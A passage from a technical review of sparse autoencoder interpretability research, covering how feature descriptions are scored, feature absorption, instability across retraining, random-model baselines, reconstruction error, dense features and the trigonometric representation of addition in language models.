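where M is the number of passages, yₘ is 1 if the SAE feature fires in passage m and 0 if not, ŷₘ is the scorer's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree. Suppose the scorer reads 20 activating passages and 20 others, and judges 17 of the activating ones and 16 of the others correctly. The score is 33/40 = 0.825, and guessing would give about 0.5.

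A description with this score could still be useless for finding the SAE feature in ordinary text, because activating passages are rare. Paulo and colleagues put them at less than 0.01% of the relevant text. If one passage in 10,000 activates the feature, a scorer that wrongly accepts 4 out of every 20 other passages would produce about 2,000 false alarms.

Detection and fuzzing can also give the same description different scores. If an SAE feature fires on "the" only in mathematical writing, the description "the word 'the'" would score well in fuzzing, since it picks out the right token, but poorly in detection, since almost every passage contains the word. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for the embedding score.

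In one of their examples, the description "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 in detection and 0.88 in fuzzing. Another description, which began with proper and common nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts," scored 0.68 and 0.56. The second description uses only familiar words, but it is so broad that it conveys very little.

### Describing an SAE feature by its effects

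All of these scores concern the text that makes an SAE feature fire. Some SAE features look meaningless when judged by that text and make sense only when judged by what they cause the model to write. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation. It fired in contexts where such words were likely to come next, but those contexts had no simple property in common, so its detection score was only 0.6. A description of its inputs would have to summarise all the computation that leads up to the SAE feature, while its effect can be described simply as "promotes words about reputation".

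Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared two ways of writing descriptions from outputs. One multiplies the feature's direction d by W_U, the matrix that the model uses to score the next token:

w = W_U LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before this step. The result is one number per token, and a language model writes a description from the tokens with the highest and lowest numbers. The other method fixes the feature at a high strength while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. This takes more compute but measures an actual effect on the model.

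The inputs that activate a feature and the effect of amplifying it can each provide part of its description. For example, one feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature represents expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, a judge read three sets of text, each produced while amplifying a different feature, and chose the set that best matched the description. Descriptions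 written from inputs usually did better than those written from outputs on the input test, but worse on the output test. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both.

Among 100 SAE features whose descriptions passed both tests, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41. For 23, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. In the remaining 13 pairs, the descriptions had no clear relation.

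Output descriptions also helped researchers activate "dead" SAE features, which never fire on the text that researchers have collected. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 of these features from Gemma 2 2B and built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the sampled features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

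Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can only describe features that tokens in the model's vocabulary can express, and that it may struggle with features that are not naturally verbal, such as a token's position in the text. This limits its use in a search for states without words. It can show that an apparently nameless SAE feature has a simple effect, but when it finds no coherent group of tokens, the feature's effect may lie elsewhere in the computation.

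### How many SAE features have good descriptions

Early studies tested whether SAE features are easier to describe than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 entries on a one-layer model and excluded 460 that never or almost never fired. One of them then rated the interpretability of 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 SAE features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The median rating was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In a separate test, Claude used descriptions of the features and neurons to predict which tokens each would promote. It was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons, and chance was 50%.

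They also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. They found that many of this SAE's features responded to single tokens, but could make little sense of the rest. The richer features of the original model therefore reflect something it learned in training, beyond the statistics of the text.

Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, with 100 randomly chosen SAE features and 100 neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote the descriptions and predicted activations from them, and its predictions were significantly more accurate on average for the SAE features. Better-known features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, are less informative about the typical feature because the researchers selected them for having straightforward interpretations.

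Later studies report percentages that look like success rates but measure different things. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, put the median accuracy in Paulo and colleagues' work at 70–80%, and applied the same tests to SAE features specific to one language. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested SAE features without using descriptions. They checked whether the ten tokens a feature promotes most are similar in spelling and meaning, and whether its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared three SAE designs on Qwen3-8B.

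In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) also tested features without describing them. They showed people five passages, four of which activated an SAE feature, and asked them to pick out the one that did not.

| Source | SAE features tested | What the figure measures | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Samples from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 | Correct judgements in detection and fuzzing | Median 70–80% | 50% |
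| Andrylie and colleagues | 540 language-specific ones from Llama 3.2 1B | Correct judgements in detection and fuzzing | Medians 75% and 76% | 50% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 56 from SmolLM2 135M | How often people found the odd passage out | Mean 65% | 20% |
| Liu and Deng | All layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B | SAE features that promote a coherent group of tokens | 24% and 26% | Not applicable |
| *Size Doesn't Matter* | 1,000 for each design | A language model's score for predictions from descriptions | 19–21% | Not stated |

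An accuracy of 75% is an average over descriptions, not the share of SAE features that have good ones. The average would be 75% if half the descriptions were perfect and half were useless, or if all of them were mediocre. The 19–21% in *Size Doesn't Matter* must be on some other scale, since it would be far worse than guessing on an evenly split yes-or-no test, so it does not contradict the higher figures.

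The share of SAE features that meet Liu and Deng's three criteria also depends on the cutoffs. They set each cutoff at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. The pattern across layers was stable when they moved the cutoffs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost nothing in the early layers to more than half in the last. Features that fail the criteria may still be useful to the model. For example, some might help determine which earlier words a later layer draws on, without promoting any recognisable token.

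Researchers also choose which SAE features to test. Andrylie and colleagues selected features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in a language, far more often than most. *ScopeSAE* (2026) averages its score over 100 SAE features from a pool it calls interpretable, after filtering by activation strength and number of contexts. The title of a paper by He and colleagues refers to millions of interpretable features, but the paper evaluates reconstruction and whether SAE features can make a model refuse requests. Those millions of features are dictionary entries, and most have no tested description.

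Paulo and Belrose's study comes closest to giving a rate for individual SAE features. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The sample was small, and the model was tiny by current standards. Paulo and Belrose also took the test themselves, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

Paulo and Belrose reject the assumption that an interpretable SAE feature must have a meaning that fits into a few words. If people can reliably pick out the odd passage in their test, they have grasped something about the feature, even if they can't say what it is. If a feature passes the test but no description predicts its activations well, it would be a promising example of a concept that people can learn only from examples. Failing the test is harder to interpret, since people would fail on both an alien concept and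 a meaningless direction.

### Why a high score does not make a description complete

Detection usually compares passages that activate an SAE feature with unrelated ones. Suppose an SAE feature fires only on Italian coffee terms, and its description is "coffee". The scorer accepts all the activating passages and rejects nearly all the others, since few of those concern coffee. The score is close to 1, even though the SAE feature does not fire on most text about coffee.

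Sensitivity is the probability that an SAE feature fires on new text that resembles its activating text. Templeton and colleagues had found it hard to measure, partly because unbiased text about a concept is difficult to produce. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model read 15 activating passages and write ten new ones like them. They estimated sensitivity as the fraction of the new passages on which the SAE feature fired. They did not show the language model a description of the feature, so a poor description could not cause a low result. In early trials, adding descriptions had made the new passages less likely to activate the SAE feature, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

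They applied the method to an SAE with about a million entries, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 SAE features with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were good imitations, human annotators compared genuine activating text with 62 new passages that had failed to activate an SAE feature. The annotators rated 79% of these new passages and 83% of real activating passages as indistinguishable from the genuine text.

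About 6% of the SAE features with excellent scores respond to something narrower than they appear to. The true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude about 79% of the features they sampled, mostly those that fire rarely or depend on longer context. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 entries to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

An internal state with no natural-language counterpart could produce this result. If an SAE feature tracked a property that people do not notice, passages with and without the property would look alike to them. But there are also ordinary explanations, such as a more specific SAE feature, like one for algebra, firing in place of a general one for mathematics.

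Descriptions can also be too narrow. In Andrylie and colleagues' tests, the scorer was right 85% of the time when it predicted that an SAE feature would fire, but it found only 64% of the cases where one did. A description can also miss a feature's main property. The description of one SAE feature, which the researchers had selected because it is specific to English, lists idioms, filler words, hesitations and dialogue, but not English. The language model that wrote it presumably saw only English passages, so the language didn't stand out.

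Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked for such errors in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. A feature in layer 18, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", mostly behaved as expected. It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But it did not fire on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". A feature in layer 29, described as "references to coffee", fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote related words such as "casket" instead. A third feature, described as relating to exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on the exposure setting of a camera.

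Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not a representative sample, so we can't tell from them how common these errors are. But the examples do show that steering can confirm a wrong description. Anyone who amplified or suppressed the layer 29 feature only in sentences about coffee would have concluded that it represented coffee. None of these cases needs a new concept, though. For example, "words beginning with coff" is a good description of the layer 29 feature, but the automatic procedure missed it.

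Better procedures should catch many such mistakes. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system in which an agent proposes competing descriptions and writes prompts to test them. The resulting descriptions were better than those written in one attempt. A suitable agent might test the coffee description on "coffin", a word that a random sample of text would rarely include. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced ordinary sentences with a structured language for describing patterns in text. Their descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent.

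A much stricter test is to replace part of the model's computation with predictions based on the descriptions. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) starts with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces what one layer computes. It replaces the transcoder's encoder with a language model that uses each description to predict how strongly the entry should fire in the current text. If the descriptions captured everything important, the rewritten model would work about as well as the original. Paulo and Belrose call the results mostly negative. The descriptions therefore lack information that matters to the model, though better descriptions might supply it.

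## Finding out why a feature resists description

When no description predicts where an SAE feature fires, the model under study may be using a concept that people lack. But the language model that wrote the description may also have missed an obvious pattern, or the SAE may have split a familiar concept in an unusual way or learned a feature that the model under study doesn't use. Researchers can test each of these explanations. The simplest test is to have a person read the passages where the feature fires.

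### Having a person look

*DECODE* presents a system that helps people do this for a whole dictionary. Its developers applied it to an SAE with 16,384 entries, trained on layer 31 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE feature they collected 20 activating passages, spread across weak and strong activations. Three language models each wrote a description, and the developers computed fuzzing, detection and embedding scores for all of them. Three experts, who had all done research on interpreting models, then sorted the SAE features into five categories. These are the shares that follow from their counts:

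| Category | What it means | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions fit the passages | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic, field or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two SAE features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
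| Noisy activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |

In 5–9% of SAE features (the two "missed" categories combined), a person could see a pattern that the language models missed. Those features have adequate descriptions that the automatic procedure failed to find. The 43–46% that are noisy according to the experts' labels are harder to interpret.

One reason is that more than 99% of the labels are extrapolations. Each expert spent about two hours labelling and gave a final category to only 85–106 SAE features by hand. A classifier labelled the rest, on the assumption that features with similar scores and activation statistics belong in the same category. To check the results, one of the developers, with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, independently labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. The measure of agreement was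 macro-F1, which is 1 when two sets of labels match exactly and weights rare and common categories equally. Against this reference set, the experts' hand labels scored 0.60–0.65 and the extrapolated labels scored 0.23–0.29.

The system deliberately picks ambiguous features for people to label, so the extrapolation probably works better on ordinary ones. But only 18–24% of the features that the experts labelled by hand were noisy, about half the extrapolated share. Neither figure comes from a random sample, so the true share could be well below 43%.

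Human judgement still caught noisy features that the scores missed. When the developers sorted the SAE features by score alone, they recognised only 10% of the features labelled noisy in the reference set and classed 58% of them as well explained. Each expert recognised 67–87% of the noisy features, with extrapolated labels included.

People also disagree about what counts as a pattern. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones. One expert read a summary of an SAE feature's descriptions, "missing", before looking at its passages, and found few that fit. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and decided that the description was right. *DECODE* treats this change of mind as a likely case of anchoring, in which reading the description first made the expert more willing to find a match, though the pattern may have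 been subtle and taken time to see.

A larger problem is that the noisy category depends on what the judges can recognise. If an SAE feature tracked a concept that no expert had, its passages would look unrelated, and an expert would call it noisy. An expert might also call a feature noisy if it makes sense only from its effects, like the one for reputation in Gemma 2 9B. *DECODE* acknowledges that such features may need their own category. The noisy features may therefore include states without words, mixed with an unknown number of other things.

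### Concepts cut in odd places

One of the experts noticed an SAE feature that fires on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that fires on "state". When the expert compared them, the first appeared to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state". A researcher who saw only the first feature might look for an unfamiliar concept to explain the strange exception.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show how SAE training produces exceptions like this. The cause is a pair of properties in which one implies the other. For example, any token that is the word "short" also starts with S. Suppose the model represents these two properties with perpendicular directions of length 1, s for "starts with S" and t for "is the word 'short'". At the word "short", the activation contains s + t, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

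- It can have one entry with direction s and another with direction t. Both fire at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ.
- It can give the "short" entry the direction s + t and switch off the "starts with S" entry at this word. One entry fires, and the penalty is λ‖s + t‖ = √2 λ, or about 1.41λ.

Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one that activates fewer entries. The "starts with S" entry then does not activate on "short", although the model represents "short" as starting with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific entry has absorbed the general property. Absorption works only because "short" always starts with S. If t could occur without s, the merged entry would sometimes add s where it did not belong. They confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently,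 but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

Chanin and colleagues then found a real case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. To see which feature carried the spelling information, they had the model name the first letter of "short" and measured how much each SAE feature contributed to the right answer. The "short" feature contributed far more than any other, but its contribution almost vanished when they first subtracted the "starts with S" direction from it. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features.

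Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which a concept divides along a line that people can describe. For example, one of the SAEs studied has separate entries for words starting with lowercase L and words starting with uppercase L. Each entry has a good description, so the split does no harm here. Absorption instead leaves a description with unexplained exceptions, like Grindrod's "women's names other than Lily". The remedy is to find the entry that covers the exceptions and describe both entries together.

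That is difficult when nobody knows what the whole concept is. Chanin and colleagues measure absorption with a probe, which needs labelled examples. *DECODE* needs no labels, because its users compare pairs of SAE features with similar directions. But by default it shows only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The "short" feature's similarity to the probe's "starts with S" direction was only 0.12. The share of incoherent splitting in the table may therefore be tiny because the experts were comparing features with similar directions.

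An SAE can also merge unrelated properties. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough to describe any coloured shape, but two must fire each time. With nine entries, one for each combination, only one has to fire, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours this even if the model treats colour and shape as separate. "Blue square" is easy to describe, but an entry that merged two less familiar properties might not be.

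Leask and colleagues took such entries apart by training a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's entries. The second SAE split GPT-2's "Einstein" entry into parts that respond to scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check the method, they gave a language model descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it which of five entries the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If an apparently nameless SAE feature splits into a few parts like these, a list of the parts may describe it well enough. But the parts reproduced only 55% of the variation in the directions, so a breakdown that looks sensible can still leave out something important.

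### Training the SAE again

SAE training starts from random numbers, and many features do not reappear when researchers train another SAE from different ones. One would expect a feature to reappear if it matched something the language model really uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting numbers. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other SAE, both in the direction it adds to the reconstruction and in the pattern that activates it. Two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

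An SAE feature can still be describable if it doesn't reappear in a second SAE. Features found in both SAEs had better descriptions on average, but a feature found in only one SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features return. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, using the same data in the same order. They then picked one SAE and gave each of its features a return rate:

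p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a direction whose cosine similarity is at least 0.7) / 95

An SAE feature counted as stable if its rate was at least 0.95, and unstable if it was 0.05 or lower. Most features fell near one end or the other. In two tallies, 45% and 52% were stable, and 8% and 10% were unstable.

The unstable features were poor candidates for states without words, since most had descriptions with a detection score above 0.7. These descriptions typically concerned spelling, such as "the substring 'wr' at the start of words". A typical description of a stable feature covered the phrase "so as to" and similar ways of expressing purpose. Among descriptions that scored above 0.7, "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. GPT-5 could sort features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the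 descriptions alone.

An SAE feature can also reflect something real and still not reappear in another SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones, and that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same part of activation space. If two people each draw a pair of perpendicular axes on the same sheet of paper, their axes will probably point in different directions, but either pair can describe every point on the sheet. Similarly, different SAEs may learn different directions within the same region.

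Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. They trained several SAEs on the data, which recovered the eighty almost every time but the twenty only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this shows one way instability can arise and does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. Still, a researcher should not discard a candidate just because its direction fails to reappear, since the region around it may reappear, especially if the model uses several dimensions together to represent one property.

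The share of unstable features also depends on the SAE and the language model. On the same layer of GPT-2, SAEs of the older ReLU design had fewer than 1% unstable features, although they explained less of the variance. Among the TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries, the unstable share ranged from 22% in an early layer of GPT-2 to 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. Longer training lowered the share, but in the main GPT-2 setting it levelled off at about 8%.

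### Comparing with a model that has learned nothing

An SAE feature can have a good description even if it has nothing to do with what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. A random copy cannot predict text and has learned no concepts, but descriptions of its SAE features often had fuzzing scores close to those for the trained model. The gap in scores was visible in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones.

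The likely reason is that a random network still processes a given word consistently. Each token begins with its own list of numbers, and the network turns that list into another that is still characteristic of the token. An SAE can pick out this pattern, and a description such as "the word 'the'" will score well. To check this, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random numbers each time a token appeared, so the same word no longer had a consistent starting point. The scores then fell almost to chance.

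The random models' SAE features also tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as would be expected if they represented something more abstract. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still find learned features in trained models, but that a high average score alone does not show this.

Retraining the SAE distinguishes the two cases better. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the feature descriptions could still score highly, but few of the same features appeared in different SAEs.

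The random model provides a baseline for the search for states without words. Suppose researchers fail to describe 20% of the SAE features in a trained model. If they also fail to describe 20% in a random copy, the failures give no reason to think that training produced concepts people lack. If they fail to describe only 2% in the random copy, the additional failures in the trained model need a different explanation.

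### Removing the feature

Even an SAE feature that returns may have no effect on what the model writes. The direct test is to remove it and see whether the output changes. Gerasimov and colleagues tested groups of features by replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE reconstruction that left out the group, then measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still worsened the predictions much more.

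A small average effect can be misleading, though. If an SAE feature fires on one token in a million, removing it will barely change the model's average performance, even if the feature determines what the model writes at that token. Researchers should therefore measure its effect on passages where it fires. If two features have nearly the same direction, one may make up for the removal of the other, so researchers have to remove both before they can conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

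### When a feature counts as a state without words

These checks suggest five conditions that an SAE feature should meet before anyone counts it as a state without words:

1. **It is reproducible.** The direction, or the small region of activation space around it, returns when researchers retrain the SAE. Similar undescribed features are also much rarer in a randomly initialised copy of the model.
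2. **The model uses it.** Removing it changes the output on passages where it fires, by more than removing an arbitrary direction of the same strength would.
3. **It is consistent.** Amplifying or suppressing it has the same kind of effect in different contexts. This is a better test than asking whether the activating passages look alike, since passages that share an unfamiliar property may look unrelated to people.
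4. **It is not a mixture or a fragment of features that people can describe.** It does not break into a few describable parts, and no other SAE feature covers its exceptions.
5. **No describer has produced an adequate description.** Several language models and several people have tried, using both the text that activates the feature and the effects of changing it.

The fifth condition can only be met provisionally, because a better describer may appear later. The first two could also wrongly exclude a real state, such as one so rare that some SAEs miss it. A feature that meets all five conditions would be a strong candidate, but it need not be an alien concept, since people might still learn it.

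None of these studies ran all five tests on the same feature, but the work on GPT-2 indicates where candidates might be. In the dictionary whose descriptions Gerasimov and colleagues analysed, 6,547 stable features had a description that scored above 0.7. Their two tallies imply that such a dictionary has about 7,300 to 8,600 stable features in total. If they scored every one, then very roughly 800 to 2,000 features, or 5–12% of the dictionary, are stable but have no good description. Many of these would probably fail the fifth condition once other describers tried, because a single language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the descriptions. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, is also an unlikely place to find concepts that people lack if such concepts appear mainly as models overtake people.

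### Counting features or counting their effects

Suppose that researchers had tested a whole dictionary and found a set U of features that met all five conditions. They could report how common these are in two ways:

share by number = (features in U) / (all features)

share by effect = (sum of eᵢ over features in U) / (sum of eᵢ over all features)

Here eᵢ is how much worse the model predicts text when feature i is removed. The two shares can differ greatly. For example, a dictionary might have 1,000 features, with 100 in U and an effect of 1 for each of the other 900.

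| Effects of the 100 features in U | Share by number | Share by effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 each | 10% | 10/910 = 1% |
| 1 each | 10% | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| 50 each for ten of them, 0.1 each for the other ninety | 10% | 509/1,409 = 36% |

The 43–46% noisy share in *DECODE* is a share by number. The experts did not measure effects, so their figure cannot be converted into a share by effect.

Stable features tend to have both better descriptions and larger effects, which suggests that weighting features by effect would reduce the undescribed share. But a finding in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) suggests the opposite. Across hundreds of SAEs, the most dominant features were systematically harder to interpret. A feature's dominance is its strength divided by the total strength of all the features that fire on the same input, averaged over inputs. In dictionaries of 4,000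 to 128,000 entries, the ten features that fired most often typically supplied about 8% of the total activation strength, and in some SAEs more than 30%.

However, a feature that dominates by firing strongly on almost every input may have little effect on which token comes next. Adding up the effects of individual features is also unreliable, because features can make up for each other's absence. A better estimate would come from removing all the undescribed features at once, separately removing a set of described features that fire equally often, and comparing how much each removal harms the model's predictions.

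## What sparse autoencoders leave out

A count of SAE features that lack a description can miss some representations that have no natural-language counterpart. An SAE reconstructs only part of each activation, so such a representation could lie in the part it fails to reconstruct. Each feature is also a single direction, so a representation could be spread across several features that make no sense individually.

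### Reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is what remains of an activation x after subtracting the SAE's estimate of it:

e(x) = x − x̂

Researchers also call an SAE's error "dark matter", and it is often large. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), each of Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Much of this could represent ordinary concepts. If an SAE has no entry for a particular London borough, for example, that borough's direction will end up in the error.

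If omissions of this kind cause the error, a linear function of the activation should predict much of it, because the dot product of the activation with a missing feature's direction roughly measures that feature's strength. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted linear functions to 150,000 activations and evaluated them on about 97,000 others. The functions predicted 15–72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE, and 70–95% of the variation in its squared length. Larger and smaller SAEs also mostly had high error on the same tokens.

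The part that a linear function cannot predict is more interesting for a search for states without words. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, it stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries stayed fixed. Only the predictable part shrank. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted this curve to the total unexplained share, where N is the number of entries:

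0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317)

The curve gives 31% for 16,384 entries and 22% for about a million. If the trend continued, no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6%.

Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the unpredictable part of the error and another on the predictable part. The first left 59% of the variance unexplained and the second 54%, and descriptions of the first SAE's features were about five percentage points less accurate. They conclude that the unpredictable part probably contains fewer features that a larger SAE would learn. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the unpredictable part still affects the model. A stronger algorithm for choosing the active entries reduced the total error slightly but barely changed the unpredictable part.

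According to the survey, the 15–72% is an average over the entries of the error vector, which vary by different amounts, so it is not a share of the total error. Predicting part of the error also doesn't show that this part consists of interpretable features, and the 18.6% floor is an extrapolation. Some of the error has ordinary causes, such as dictionary entries that never fire or strengths that the SAE underestimates. The survey also includes a study that weighted the error by its influence. Researchers replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with a dictionary of ten million entries and traced the paths from input to output. Weighted by strength, 39% of those paths passed through the error.

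A small reconstruction error would not show that an SAE had found all the features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. One SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, although an SAE of another design recovered nearly all of them. When some features were more common than others, the best design recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%. The recovered features were the most active ones, which is another reason to expect SAEs to miss rare states.

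Even a dictionary that is optimal for its training objective can leave a feature in the reconstruction error, according to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026). In SAEs trained on web text and tested on computer code, the clearest signs of missing structure involved whitespace. People have a word for whitespace, so finding a feature in the error is not evidence that it lacks a name. Researchers who described every entry of a dictionary that explains 70% of the variance would still not have examined the other 30%.

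### Features that fire on much of the text

Some states are in the dictionary but look like errors. Most SAE features fire rarely, but "dense" features fire on 10–50% of tokens. The passages that activate a dense feature have so little in common that a person would probably call the feature noisy. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) investigated whether dense features are by-products of SAE training.

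Researchers removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense features from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the model's activations. Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies both ways along a line.

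Sun and colleagues then worked out what many of these features do in Gemma 2 2B. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Others promote tokens that begin with a particular letter. One of these fires on 16% of tokens, and of the 100 tokens it affects most, 98 begin with R. Each of these features can be described in a phrase, but a describer looking for a shared topic would not find that description.

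Another group of dense features has little direct effect on which token comes next. They mostly promote tokens that the model rarely saw in training, so lists of these tokens are as uninformative as the passages that activate the features. Sun and colleagues found that the activation of one pair closely follows the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Removing the pair lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when they froze the rescaling step before the output, which suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through that step. This group made up 40% of the dense features in one late layer, though some features in it had no noticeable effect on entropy.

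The hardest group of features to describe has no fixed topic. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues amplified one member of the pair, the model's continuation moved toward the topic that the feature had marked in that text. A language model judged these continuations by comparing them with examples. Its verdict was uncertain 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text and 71% of the time when they came from other texts.

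These features may work somewhat like "the former" and "the latter", whose role is easy to state although what they refer to changes. If so, they can be described adequately by their role instead of by a topic. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features might instead represent some general property that is hard to interpret. The experiment does not rule this out, and if it is true, the features could be representations without natural-language counterparts.

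### Adding numbers by rotation

Some properties need more than one direction to represent them. The example worked out in the most detail is how language models add whole numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99.

They first gave GPT-J each number from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in its activations. The clearest patterns repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, there was also a roughly straight-line trend. They added a pattern with a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. Their formula for the activation of a number a is

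helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets contain nine numbers, which the matrix C turns into an activation. Each cosine-sine pair gives a position on a circle, so the formula describes one position on a line and four on circles. With only one circle, the represented numbers would form a helix around the line.

A model can add two numbers stored this way by adding their angles. For 27 + 15, the angles are as follows, leaving out full turns:

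| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 15 | Angle for the sum | What the sum's angle means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The answer is even |
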